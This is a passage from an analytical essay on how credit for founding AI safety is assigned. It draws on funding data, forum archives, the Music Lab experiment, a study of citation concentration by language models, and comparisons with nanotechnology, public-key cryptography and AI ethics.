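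The FTX Future Fund, another large donor, lasted less than a year. It was set up with the profits of a cryptocurrency exchange and announced about $160 million in funding in 2022, but the dataset includes only $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety from before the exchange collapsed that November. The collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the recipients' work, so it could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare organisations that had already received their money with those still waiting for it, and see which ones people remember in ten years.

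Governments began funding the field in 2023 and, according to the dataset, overtook philanthropists at about that time. The largest sum is about $159 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute and its predecessor, followed by $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union have also contributed. Governments have also started to change the field's name. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its title with "Security", and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If applicants describe their work as security to get this funding, future histories may start with computer security researchers instead of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, though it is too early to tell.

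The dataset has serious limits as evidence about founders. It dates MIRI from 2005, when the institute reoriented towards AI risk, so it omits the founding in 2000 and the Atkinses. For 2005 to 2013 it records only nine events and almost no money, which leaves out Thiel's support. The recent years look busier partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. The data show how much a fund gave to a direction of research, but working out how much each organisation received takes further work because grant recipients are named only in free-text notes.

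### Two totals for the same money

The dataset gives two figures for Open Philanthropy. The first, $176.8 million, is the sum of the individual grants that the compiler could identify. The second, about $304.5 million, is the sum of annual totals. Many of the same dollars are in both. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $43.2 million in 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI. Adding the OpenAI grant to that year's total would count the grant twice and give $73.2 million.

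The individual grants from all funders come to $763.6 million:

| Funder | Itemised grants, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 176.8 | 23% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144.0 | 19% |
| Future of Life Institute | 39.0 | 5% |
| FTX Future Fund | 18.7 | 2% |
| Other philanthropists | 36.8 | 5% |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 159.0 | 21% |
| ARIA | 74.0 | 10% |
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | 5% |
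| Other governments | 69.5 | 9% |
| AI companies' joint safety fund | 9.2 | 1% |

Governments account for 44 per cent of this sum, but this overstates their share because several of their entries are budgets announced for the next four or five years, while most philanthropic entries are grants already made. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's entry combines six annual totals. Neither figure includes venture capital for safety companies, about $268 million, because investors expect a return. The table gives a fair idea of who the large funders are, but it is not suitable for calculating how much the world has spent on AI safety.

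### Whether credit follows money

If large grants had created the founders' reputations, the grants should have come first. For MIRI and FHI they came later.

| | Early support | Signs of recognition | Large grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Thiel, from 2006 | MIRI post on the "Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition", 2013 | $3.75 million in 2017 |
| FHI | James Martin's gift, 2005 | The same post, 2013; *Superintelligence*, 2014 | About $2 million in 2017 and £13 million in 2018 |

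The 2013 post is weak evidence of recognition, since MIRI published it. Open Philanthropy's decision to seek Bostrom out is better evidence. While investigating catastrophic risks from science and technology, it spoke with him about approaches to AI safety research and published notes of the conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2015). He had therefore come to its attention about two years before its first large grant to FHI. Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in 2016, with $500,000, despite strong reservations about its research. The grant may have reassured other donors, but it cannot explain the reputation MIRI already had.

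The early, smaller gifts fit the survival explanation much better. FHI could pay salaries nine years before *Superintelligence* was published. Thiel's support began in the same year as Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky wrote his posts there as an employee of the Singularity Institute. About a million dollars, spread over several years, probably did more for the founders' credit than the tens of millions that followed, because hardly anyone else then had a paid job thinking about the subject. We do not know whom Thiel and Martin turned down, or whether those people would have done as well.

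Large gifts made after AI safety was founded do not seem to have brought their recipients any credit for founding it. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown, in 2019. That is almost four times what it had given MIRI by 2022, yet neither the centre nor its first director appears in accounts of how AI safety began. Timing partly explains this, as it does for Hinton and Bengio.

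Donors usually do not get the credit themselves, either. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk are missing from Ngo's list of founders, but Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy is on it. Unlike the others, Karnofsky published long explanations of what he thought about AI risk and why. Weaver also wrote about the field he was funding and gave it a name. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with people's tendency to credit those whose writing they know.

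There is no good evidence on whether donors reward a clear founding story. MIRI's claim to have come first might help it raise money. To find out, one would have to compare MIRI's appeals to donors with its other accounts of its history, year by year, and see whether MIRI dropped the Atkinses from the appeals first.

Money and credit can also come apart within the field. The dataset compares each direction's share of papers with its share of grants. If a direction has A papers and M dollars in grants, and all the directions together have A* papers and M* dollars, the ratio is:

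R = (A / M) / (A* / M*)

A ratio (R) of 1 means that a direction has as many papers per dollar as the field as a whole. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, R is about 37. Papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although the dataset includes only $1.04 million in grants for it, so researchers evidently did not wait for donors. Agent foundations, the mathematical work associated with MIRI, has fewer papers per dollar than the field as a whole, but the keyword count may miss older papers that did not use the term.

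Interpretability is less of an exception than its ratio makes it appear. It would have needed about $38 million in grants to reach a ratio of 1 at the field's existing average. The dataset records a single $50 million venture investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, but leaves it out of the calculation. It also leaves out salaries at AI companies. Chris Olah, whose "Circuits" articles of 2020 did much to establish the subject, was working at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. Measuring how money affected his reputation would require those companies' research budgets, which they do not publish in that detail.

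## Examining how internet forums and archives affect credit

The people who started AI safety argued mostly on mailing lists and blogs, and much of what they wrote is still online. This should make credit fairer, because dated messages help settle disputes over priority and nobody needed a university job to join in. But an archive contains only what people wrote down, and a forum's design affects which of its thousands of old posts people still read.

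### How four forums assign credit

None of the field's main forums has a rule for deciding who deserves credit for an idea. Credit depends on how readers find a post and what they link to afterwards. The last column of the table is an inference from each forum's design.

| Forum | Opened | How readers find a contribution | Who tends to gain credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL4 | 2000 | By date and thread in a public archive | People whom other members remember and quote |
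| Overcoming Bias | 2006 | Newest posts first, then links from later posts | Regular authors who link to their own work |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Votes, reference pages and recommended series | Authors of popular posts and of introductory series |
| Alignment Forum | 2018 | Votes by approved members | Members, and newcomers whom they trust |

SL4 was a mailing list without votes. Its archive shows who wrote each message and when, but doesn't mark the good ones. A good remark from 2002 brings its author credit only if somebody remembers it and links to it.

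On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky built long arguments out of short posts that linked to earlier ones, so a reader who followed the links mostly found more of his posts. LessWrong arranged these posts into series called the Sequences, and members often told newcomers to read them before taking part. MIRI published an edited version as a book in 2015. Yudkowsky's posts in effect became the forum's textbook, and readers of a textbook rarely check where its ideas came from. A member referring to one of these ideas would link to Yudkowsky's post even if Good or Vinge had said much the same.

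Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article critical of the field, reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join. It also names Yudkowsky as MIRI's founder and leaves out Brian and Sabine Atkins, as Burden et al. do.

Coining a term can also bring credit. LessWrong has reference pages for its common terms, and these often link to the post that introduced the term. Someone who gives an idea a memorable name can therefore expect links when others use it, while someone who had the same idea but never named it may get none. One forum commenter worried that, without agreed standards of rigour, researchers would have an incentive to invent new terminology.

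LessWrong members vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called karma, affects how long a post stays prominent. On the current version of the site, members with more karma have heavier votes, so people who earned respect early have more say over who earns it next. Transformer reports that authors on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot for research, need "significant trust" from existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. They can earn that trust by posting a lot of good work to LessWrong.

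These rules resemble the urn model, in which each piece of credit makes the next more likely. But that model includes no differences in quality, whereas forum members can read a post before voting. To measure how much visible popularity matters when quality also differs, someone would have to run the same history several times.

### The Music Lab experiment

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them free. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

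The site randomly put a fifth of the participants in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world, so the same market developed separately eight times.

In the first experiment, with 7,149 people, the site showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, with 7,192 people, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

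Let m_i be song i's share of all downloads in a world, and S the number of songs. Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single song gets every download:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S)

They measured a song's unpredictability as the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds. For example, if a song had 10 per cent of the downloads in one world, 4 per cent in another and 1 per cent in a third, the differences would be 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 6 points. With eight worlds, there are 28 pairs.

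In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger when the site ranked the songs by popularity.

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and found that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. They suggested that experts fail to predict hits because the outcome is partly unpredictable, not because the experts are incompetent. Within any one world, however, the hits would have looked predictable in retrospect, because so many people seemed to agree on them.

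The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparison within each. Women and girls made up 36 per cent of participants in the first and 74 per cent in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubted that this had much effect. The ranked list showed which songs other people liked, but it also made those songs easier to reach. Convenience may have mattered a great deal, because the median participant listened to only one song.

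*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers inverted the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Most songs then gained or lost popularity in line with the false counts. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order.

### What carries over to a forum

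LessWrong shares the main features of the second experiment. It shows scores, gives popular posts more prominence, and has far more posts than anyone can read. A post that gets a few votes in its first hours will get more readers, who may add their own votes. If the Music Lab results apply, excellent posts by unknown authors will seldom disappear completely, but luck will strongly affect which of the many fairly good posts people remember.

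There are several differences, which do not all work in the same direction:

- The bands were unknown, while forum readers usually know the author's name and reputation.
- Participants in Music Lab could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. Forum members return for years and argue about posts, which gives them time to correct a mistake or to reinforce one.
- A listener who likes a song cannot be wrong about liking it, whereas an argument can have an error that a careful reader will find.
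- All 48 songs were available from the start, but an early forum post gains links for years before a later post on the same idea exists.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media attention, than in their experiment. It may also be stronger on a forum whose members share houses, employers and funders, as Transformer reports many AI safety researchers do.

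Before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences on Overcoming Bias, which did not show scores for posts, so visible votes cannot have given him his early lead. They could only have reinforced a reputation he had already earned in other ways. They better explain the rise of people who joined LessWrong later.

LessWrong members knew from the beginning that names and scores could affect how readers judged comments. In 2009 one member wrote a browser script that hid both, so that readers could judge each comment on its merits. Because people chose whether to use the script, comparing their votes with other readers' votes would not be a fair experiment. LessWrong could run a fair one by hiding authors' names and scores from a random half of readers for the first day after each post appears. If well-known authors got fewer votes from those readers than from the others, their names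 must have brought them some votes.

We can't run such an experiment on the history of AI safety. We can measure how unequally the field's credit is distributed, as the earlier counts did, but measuring how unpredictable that distribution is would require comparing at least two histories. A historian who finds Yudkowsky's rise inevitable has seen only one outcome, like a listener who has seen only one of the eight charts.

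### A sociological study of the community

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published the closest sociological study of the field in 2024, in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports that the issue's introduction argued that the power and wealth of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

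Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They began their qualitative study around 2022 by looking at the people and projects that the FTX Future Fund supported, then analysed the community's practices at four "sites". CITP, the Princeton research centre where they worked, lists these as online community-building, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

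Online community-building includes forums and career advice. A student may join a reading group, find the forums, get career advice from an organisation in the same movement, and apply to a company or research group that other members recommend. Ahmed has described a small canon that such people tend to read, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and books by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Researchers post work on the forums without formal peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the problem is urgent.

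Each site could affect credit, although the study is not about credit. Reading groups and career advisers choose which authors newcomers read first. Forecasts have dates, so people can later point to those that came true. Research papers list their authors and the work they cite. Prizes let a few judges, usually with a donor's money, publicly declare whose work was best. These are inferences, because Ahmed and colleagues did not count how often members named each founder or test whether prizewinners later got more credit for comparable work.

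The study's timing also limits what it can show about founding. Because the Singularity Institute was more than twenty years old by 2022 and the community already had its canon, the study can show how members pass on a list of important names, but not how those names got there. Starting with a large fund's recipients also makes it harder to see people who left or never got funding. To find them, someone would have to search the SL4 archive for active members who later disappeared and ask what became of them.

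### Why writers get the credit

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment research at AI companies, shows how much historians depend on what people published. Ngo describes how, around 2016, researchers began moving towards experiments on systems like those companies were building. He says Dario Amodei was one of the main people behind the new approach, and that Carl Shulman seems to have had some similar ideas. But Amodei published little about his views, and Shulman did not publish his until much later, so Ngo tells the story mostly through Paul Christiano, who wrote about his thinking at length.

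Ngo is open about this choice and acknowledges that many other people influenced events in "less legible ways". Readers who repeat his account may drop that qualification, as authors often do when they compress a history into a sentence. Suppose two people each have ten good ideas, and the first publishes eight while the second publishes two. A historian who has only the public texts will credit the first with 80 per cent of the ideas, though each had half.

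The history of scaling, the idea that AI systems become much more capable with more computing power, has a similar gap. According to Ngo, Amodei wrote a long document in about 2018 that argued for a "big blob of compute", but never released it. Ngo says the closest public texts are probably "The Bitter Lesson" by the computer scientist Richard Sutton and a post on the scaling hypothesis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Only people who saw Amodei's document can say what it added to these texts, which anyone can cite. Ngo's history also includes, from memory, a talk that Jan Leike gave to DeepMind's safety team in 2019, which used similar reasoning to predict that human-level AI was about six years away.

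Frequent writing on a forum may also help one version of an idea become better known than others. Around 2018, researchers made three proposals for scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to check alone. Christiano proposed "iterated amplification", Geoffrey Irving proposed "debate" and Leike proposed "recursive reward modeling". Ngo thinks the three may well have been equivalent, but alignment researchers discussed Christiano's by far the most. Christiano had been posting on LessWrong since 2010. However, the proposals were not independent, since Christiano also co-wrote the paper on debate. Forum members may also have found his version more interesting for other reasons.

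Public writing also exposes its author to blame. In a highly critical history, Ngo argues that alignment researchers helped companies advance dangerous technology. Ngo thanks Christiano for recording enough of his reasoning to let others trace what went wrong, then spends much of the essay on Christiano's mistakes. People who kept their reasoning private are harder to criticise. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed OpenAI's push for larger language models internally, but readers cannot check this in the public record.

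Some researchers have little choice about what they publish. According to Transformer, AI companies began restricting their employees' publications and posts around 2022. One former OpenAI employee described a review process in which policy, legal and communications staff looked for anything unflattering, and said it affected which projects people were willing to start. Historians will not credit researchers for work that a company keeps secret, though the company may promote them for it.

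Insiders can remember people whom the archive misses. Shulman is on Ngo's list of founders, for example, although the *Timeline of AI safety* barely mentions him. Colleagues who talked to him knew what he had contributed, but once they retire or forget, historians will have only the texts.

### Dated posts as claims to priority

An archive can also help people whom the usual histories overlook. Wei Dai's forum profile lists several "claims to fame". One is a 1998 description of a digital currency called b-money, ten years before Bitcoin. Dai also claims to have been the first to argue for pausing AI development because making AI safe is technically so difficult, and gives the dates of two posts, on SL4 in 2004 and LessWrong in 2011.

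Anyone can check whether the posts exist and what they argue, but it is much harder to check that nobody made the argument earlier, because it might have been in a private email or on a list that has since gone offline. Dai's claim also depends on the specific reason for the pause, because Bill Joy had already urged people in 2000 to give up some dangerous technologies, including intelligent robots.

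The history of b-money shows how an archive can help a little-known author get credit. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, cited Dai's proposal as the first reference in the 2008 paper that introduced the currency. Nakamoto learned of the proposal from another cryptographer, Adam Back, who had noticed the similarity, rather than by searching. Back could point to the proposal because it was on a web page, but it might have remained uncited if he had not done so.

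The forums' archives do less to secure credit for people who publish elsewhere. According to Transformer, some academics who specialize in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability research rarely engage with academic conferences and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. If later forum members cite the post that reintroduced a method, the academic who first published the method will lose credit, even if the conference kept careful records.

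### Writers and organisers

Many people in AI safety think the field gives writers too much status. A field-builder at MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, argued in a forum post that the community undervalues people who found and run organisations, compared with researchers and prolific writers. The field-builder blamed a culture that admires the "lone genius" and a tendency for podcasts and career guides to feature researchers. The post lists Yudkowsky among successful founders who work mainly on research.

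This fits what happened to Brian and Sabine Atkins, who left no body of writing that newcomers read. But the post is weak evidence of a general pattern. Its author admits to a conflict of interest and calls many of its points "hot takes". It reports that applications to mentor at MATS grow about 2.2-fold a year while the number of researchers in safety jobs grows only 1.25-fold, but a shortage of money or suitable jobs could also explain the gap.

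People who check other researchers' work may have the same problem as organisers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that AI research gives critics and replicators too little reward. It proposes giving career credit for finding flaws and rewarding independent verification at least as highly as original discovery. It also proposes permanent identifiers for datasets and models, which would let people cite useful work that is not a paper.

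Defenders of open archives could answer that the forums have been unusually fair to unknown people. Yudkowsky had no degree, Gwern uses a pseudonym, and Christiano was a student when he began posting on LessWrong. A journal might have rejected all three. This defence is compatible with the complaint, because an open archive helps unknown people only if they write, and does not help those who organise. Organisers can get around this by writing too, as Karnofsky did, and as the field-builder at MATS did by posting the complaint.

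### Language models as readers

Researchers now use language models to search the literature and draft reviews, so the models may begin to influence who gets credit. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would concentrate citations on a few papers even without information about which were famous.

Researchers collected 120 papers, each with between 50 and 500 citations, on knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 prompts, they picked 30 of the papers at random and asked a model to write a short review or position piece citing at most ten. The model saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, reassigned years, and no journals or citation counts. Eleven models took part, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight human experts also chose papers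 for 53 of the prompts, and a computer chose at random from the same sets of 30 for comparison.

| Who chose | Prompts | Share of citations for the 12 most cited papers | Papers never cited, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models | 120 | 23.3–30.2% | 2–20 |
| Random choice | 120 | 15.6% | 0 |
| Eleven models | 53 | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Eight experts | 53 | 18.9% | 2 |
| Random choice | 53 | 18.7% | 1.6 on average |

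The twelve papers are a tenth of the total, but even random choice gives them more than a tenth of the citations, because some papers are picked more often by chance. Every model gave them a much larger share than random choice did. The Herfindahl index for the full set of prompts was between 0.0120 and 0.0157, equivalent to 64 to 83 equally cited papers, compared with 0.0091, or 110 papers, for random choice.

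The models also tended to prefer the same papers, even across companies. Spreading the work evenly across all eleven models would remove only 28 per cent of the excess concentration, and the best combination would still leave about 55 per cent of it. Researchers who use different models may therefore cite much the same work. The experts showed no clear shared preference, but one person completed 41 of their 53 prompts, so this is a small sample of human taste.

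The authors' names were false, so fame cannot explain the result. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved the abstracts to different records, the citations moved with them, and rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. The models seemed to favour papers about central methods and theory over applied work. They may have learned this preference from the citations in their training data, or developed similar criteria for what makes a paper citable. The invented surnames did have a small effect, which accounted for most of a 5 per cent share of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences.

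The models' choices were more concentrated than random ones only when the models were limited to ten citations. In trials without that limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers. A sentence on the origins of AI safety often names only two or three people. If models share preferences about people as they do about papers, they could make the usual names even more common in such sentences.

However, an experiment on papers about one technical topic is weak evidence about the founders of a field. Given real names, a model could also draw on everything it has read about Yudkowsky and Bostrom, including the forums' archives, which contain a great deal of text by Yudkowsky and little by the Atkinses. An adapted version of the experiment could separate the effect of a person's work from that of their reputation. Researchers would give models short, accurate descriptions of what thirty early contributors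 did, ask them to name two founders, and compare the answers when the names were real, invented or swapped. If the models chose Yudkowsky's contributions under any name, they would be responding to his work. If they chose his name even when it was attached to what Sabine Atkins did, they would be repeating his reputation.

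## Comparing AI safety with other young fields

AI safety was young and depended on a few donors in the same years that its researchers debated mostly online, so its history alone cannot show which of these features concentrated the credit. The usual remedy is to compare it with fields that share only some of them.

Like AI safety, nanotechnology, which works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, had a little-known early advocate, but it later received large sums of government money. Public-key cryptography, a way of sending secret messages without agreeing on a key beforehand, began before the public had internet access, and some of its discoverers had to keep their work secret. AI ethics is about as old as AI safety and equally active online, but it has different funders.

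### Nanotechnology and a founder chosen afterwards

In 1981 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published "Molecular Engineering", a paper proposing machines that would build objects molecule by molecule. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* brought the idea to a wide audience, and he founded the Foresight Institute to promote it. Drexler developed ideas, built an institution and gained a following, much as Yudkowsky did.

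Yet many histories of nanotechnology start with "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Caltech on 29 December 1959. Feynman argued that no law of physics prevented people from arranging atoms one by one. When the US government prepared its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a 1999 brochure presented him as one of the first to describe such a future. President Clinton quoted the lecture when he announced the programme at Caltech in January 2000, partly as a compliment to his hosts.

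In *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), the anthropologist Christopher Toumey tested whether Feynman's lecture had started nanotechnology. He searched the Science Citation Index, a database of references in journals, and found three citations to the lecture in the 1960s and four in the 1970s. One of those early articles dismissed the idea of storing data in single atoms as "completely vacuous". Citations did not reach ten in any year until 1992. Toumey found only two citations to the updated version of the talk that Feynman gave in 1983.

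Toumey also asked leading scientists what had influenced them. He concentrated on three breakthroughs: the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show individual atoms; the related atomic force microscope; and the first precise arrangement of single atoms, which Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer published in 1990. Four of the people involved replied, and all denied that the lecture had influenced their work. Heinrich Rohrer, who invented the tunnelling microscope with Gerd Binnig, said neither of them had heard of the lecture until their invention was widely accepted. Eigler had read it as a student and looked it up again within weeks of first moving atoms. Four other prominent researchers also said the lecture had not influenced them.

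Toumey concluded that Feynman resembled Mendel, who came first but did not inspire the later discoverers. He also warned against reading Feynman's lecture like the prophecies of Nostradamus. The lecture contains at least a dozen suggestions, many of them only claims that something is not impossible, so an admirer can match some of them to almost any later success.

This evidence has gaps. The index spelled Feynman's name in several ways and missed at least one important article that discussed the lecture. People can also pass on an idea in conversation without citing it. The Caltech physicist Michael Roukes wrote that the lecture had inspired two decades of his research, and in 1985 two Stanford scientists shrank a page of Dickens to win a prize that Feynman had offered in the lecture. Scientists may prefer to remember their ideas as their own. Still, a text that launched a field should have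 had more than seven citations in its first twenty years. Toumey (2009) later wrote that nanotechnology would have reached the same point if Feynman had never given the talk.

### How Drexler lost ground to Feynman

Drexler did much to make Feynman famous as a founder. He had formed his own ideas before he came across a mention of Feynman's lecture in 1979 or later, but he cited it in the first sentence of his 1981 paper. The proceedings of the Foresight Institute's first conference reprinted the lecture in 1992. In *Apostolic Succession*, Toumey (2005) credits Drexler with much of the lecture's rediscovery.

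| Period | Citations to Feynman's lecture | Citations to "Molecular Engineering" | Feynman's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1994 | 63 | 56 | 53% |
| 1995 to early 2005 | about 265 | 73 | 78% |

The second row is Toumey's totals of 336 and 129 minus the earlier citations. It understates Drexler's standing because it leaves out his books, but it shows how far the two texts' citation counts diverged after starting almost equal.

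Many scientists wanted nothing to do with Drexler. Stan Williams of Hewlett-Packard told Toumey that he had named his laboratory "Quantum Science Research" to avoid associations with the word "nanotechnology". Drexler blamed the leaders of the government programme, who he believed rejected his version of the field after Bill Joy's article of April 2000 made people afraid of self-replicating robots. The article may explain some of their later hostility, but the brochure and Clinton's speech both came before it. Citations to Feynman were also rising by 1992, before the government adopted him as a founder. Toumey suggests that a new science needed a founding story quickly, and that Feynman supplied an early date and a famous name.

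The less famous people who connected Feynman to the new instruments are now rarely mentioned. Conrad Schneiker, an occasional graduate student in Arizona, argued in unpublished papers from 1985 that a tunnelling microscope could move atoms as Feynman had imagined. He called it a "Feynman Machine". Binnig and Rohrer used the phrase in their Nobel lecture and cited both Feynman and an unpublished paper that Schneiker had co-written, but the name itself credits Feynman.

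In AI safety, Turing and Wiener are candidates for this kind of promotion. Both were eminent and wrote early, and because they are dead, they can't embarrass the field with new statements. Russell already introduces value alignment with Wiener's 1960 warning. Governments that now fund much of the field might prefer Turing and Wiener to Yudkowsky as founders because they are more respectable. A researcher could test this by comparing the names in official reports from before and after 2023, when governments began to fund AI safety. But Feynman's lecture took more than thirty years to become widely cited, so a change of founders may also take decades.

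### Public-key cryptography and the discoverers who kept quiet

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by meeting or sending a courier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way round this in 1976. The two people agree openly on a prime number p and another number g. One chooses a secret number a and sends g^a, and the other chooses a secret number b and sends g^b. In each case they send only the remainder after dividing by p. Each then raises the number received to his or her own secret power, and they reach the same result:

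(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab) (mod p)

If p is 11, g is 2 and the secret numbers are 3 and 4, they send each other 8 and 5, and both calculate the key as 4. An eavesdropper sees the 8 and the 5, but needs one of the secret numbers to calculate the key the same way. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret ones by trial and error. The method relies on how hard this becomes when p has hundreds of digits.

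Ralph Merkle, then a student, also invented the concept of public-key cryptography. In slides for a lecture at MIT, Ron Rivest describes Merkle's work as independent of Diffie and Hellman's. In 1977 Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman produced another practical method, RSA, named after their initials.

Three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already found the main ideas of public-key cryptography in secret. James Ellis proved in January 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found a second two months later. GCHQ disclosed their work in December 1997, shortly after Ellis died.

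Cocks and the RSA team are a much clearer case of multiple discovery than any pair of texts in early AI safety. Ellis compares their methods in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. In RSA, the sender raises a message M to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two large primes. The exponent e can take many values. Cocks used the same formula with e equal to N, so his method is a special case of RSA.

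Williamson's priority is harder to establish. His 1974 scheme differed from Diffie and Hellman's and required three messages. He described their method in a paper dated August 1976, two months after they publicly suggested the general idea and three months before they published the method itself. Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier, but this claim depends on memory.

### What changed after 1997

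The disclosure brought the GCHQ mathematicians recognition as discoverers but did not displace the people already known as founders. According to a *New York Times* report from that month, reproduced in UC Irvine's *History of Public-Key Cryptography* (2000), the public had credited Hellman, Diffie and Merkle for twenty years. Hellman sympathised with the British group but pointed out that they had agreed to work in secret. As Schneier (1998) predicted in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, nobody has renamed RSA after Cocks.

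In 2010 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) gave its hundredth Milestone award to the GCHQ three. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ trio honoured for their work on symmetric cryptography* reports that plaques went up in Cheltenham and that only Cocks attended the ceremony. The IEEE's own proposal for the award, *Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, says that public recognition had already gone to the later "re-discoveries". Diffie and Hellman then won the $1 million Turing Award for 2015, and Stanford CISAC, a research centre at their old university, called them "the inventors of public-key cryptography". A US Department of Defense profile mentions the GCHQ work but also quotes a statement that Diffie created "an entire new field of scientific inquiry".

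The British group could not recruit outsiders, and its discovery had little effect even on the military. *Going to war over prime numbers* (Campbell, 1999) reports that a leading American designer of arms-control equipment first learned of the idea from *Scientific American*. Schneier argued that GCHQ had never understood what it had found, because armies already distribute keys through a chain of command. Ellis's account contradicts part of this, since he started from the armed forces' trouble managing their keys. But Schneier is probably right that the group missed digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Williamson wrote in 1976 that he had come to distrust the whole theory. He said he needed help from someone who knew more number theory, which an academic could have sought from colleagues anywhere in the world.

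Secrecy also made the claim harder to check. Campbell quotes the historian Judith Field, who complained that GCHQ had published only electronic copies and would not supply the originals. The IEEE proposal dates the three discoveries to 1969, 1974 and 1975, while Ellis's list of internal reports gives 1970, 1973 and 1974.

People who publish can lose credit too. Merkle was named on the patent for Diffie and Hellman's method, and Hellman had said that the method should also carry Merkle's name, but Merkle did not share their Turing Award. The blog post *A Matter of Agreement* (2016) expresses puzzlement at his omission. Within GCHQ, colleagues often credited Ellis with Williamson's key exchange, even though no newspaper, prize or internet forum was involved. Ellis supposed that this was because he had explained the idea to them several times, although he had named Williamson each time.

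Good and Wiener published their warnings, so the GCHQ mathematicians are not a close parallel for them. Dario Amodei's unreleased document on scaling and the Extropians' private discussions are more similar cases. If those records became public in twenty years, the people behind them would, judging by the history of cryptography, receive honourable mentions but not replace the recognised founders.

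### AI ethics and its missing count

AI ethics should be the best comparison, because it grew in the same years as AI safety but under different patrons. But there is little evidence on who gets credit for founding it. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, analysed 692 papers on bias in AI, a topic that makes up a large part of the field. They measured the concentration of countries, institutions and citations, but did not count whom the papers named as founders.

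Authors in the United States led 48.7 per cent of the papers, and the Gini coefficient across countries was 0.78. Contributions were spread less unequally across institutions, with a coefficient of 0.39 when only first authors were counted. In the papers on general fairness methods, Google had the largest share of contributions when all authors were counted, but Carnegie Mellon had the largest share among first authors. This suggests that companies and universities both supported the work, although affiliations do not show who paid for it.

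Citations were very unequal, with a median of 9 and a mean of 93.5. Three papers received 14,541 citations, or 22 per cent of the total of about 65,000 implied by the mean. Their first authors were Ziad Obermeyer, who studied racial bias in health care, Emily Bender, who criticised large language models, and Cynthia Dwork, who gave a mathematical definition of fairness. Three leading papers by different people on different subjects would fit a field with several founders. But many researchers cite a paper for its method or example, so citation counts cannot show whether this field had one founder or several.

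Shrestha and colleagues consider their results consistent with the Matthew effect, though they did not compare the famous papers with similar work by unknown authors. Their sample starts in 2015, apart from Dwork's 2012 paper, so it omits early work such as Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article "Bias in Computer Systems". A better test would count the names in textbooks and origin sentences, as the earlier counts did for AI safety.

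The comparison also depends on how AI safety is defined. If one accepts the broad conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, the comparison is between a field and one of its own parts.

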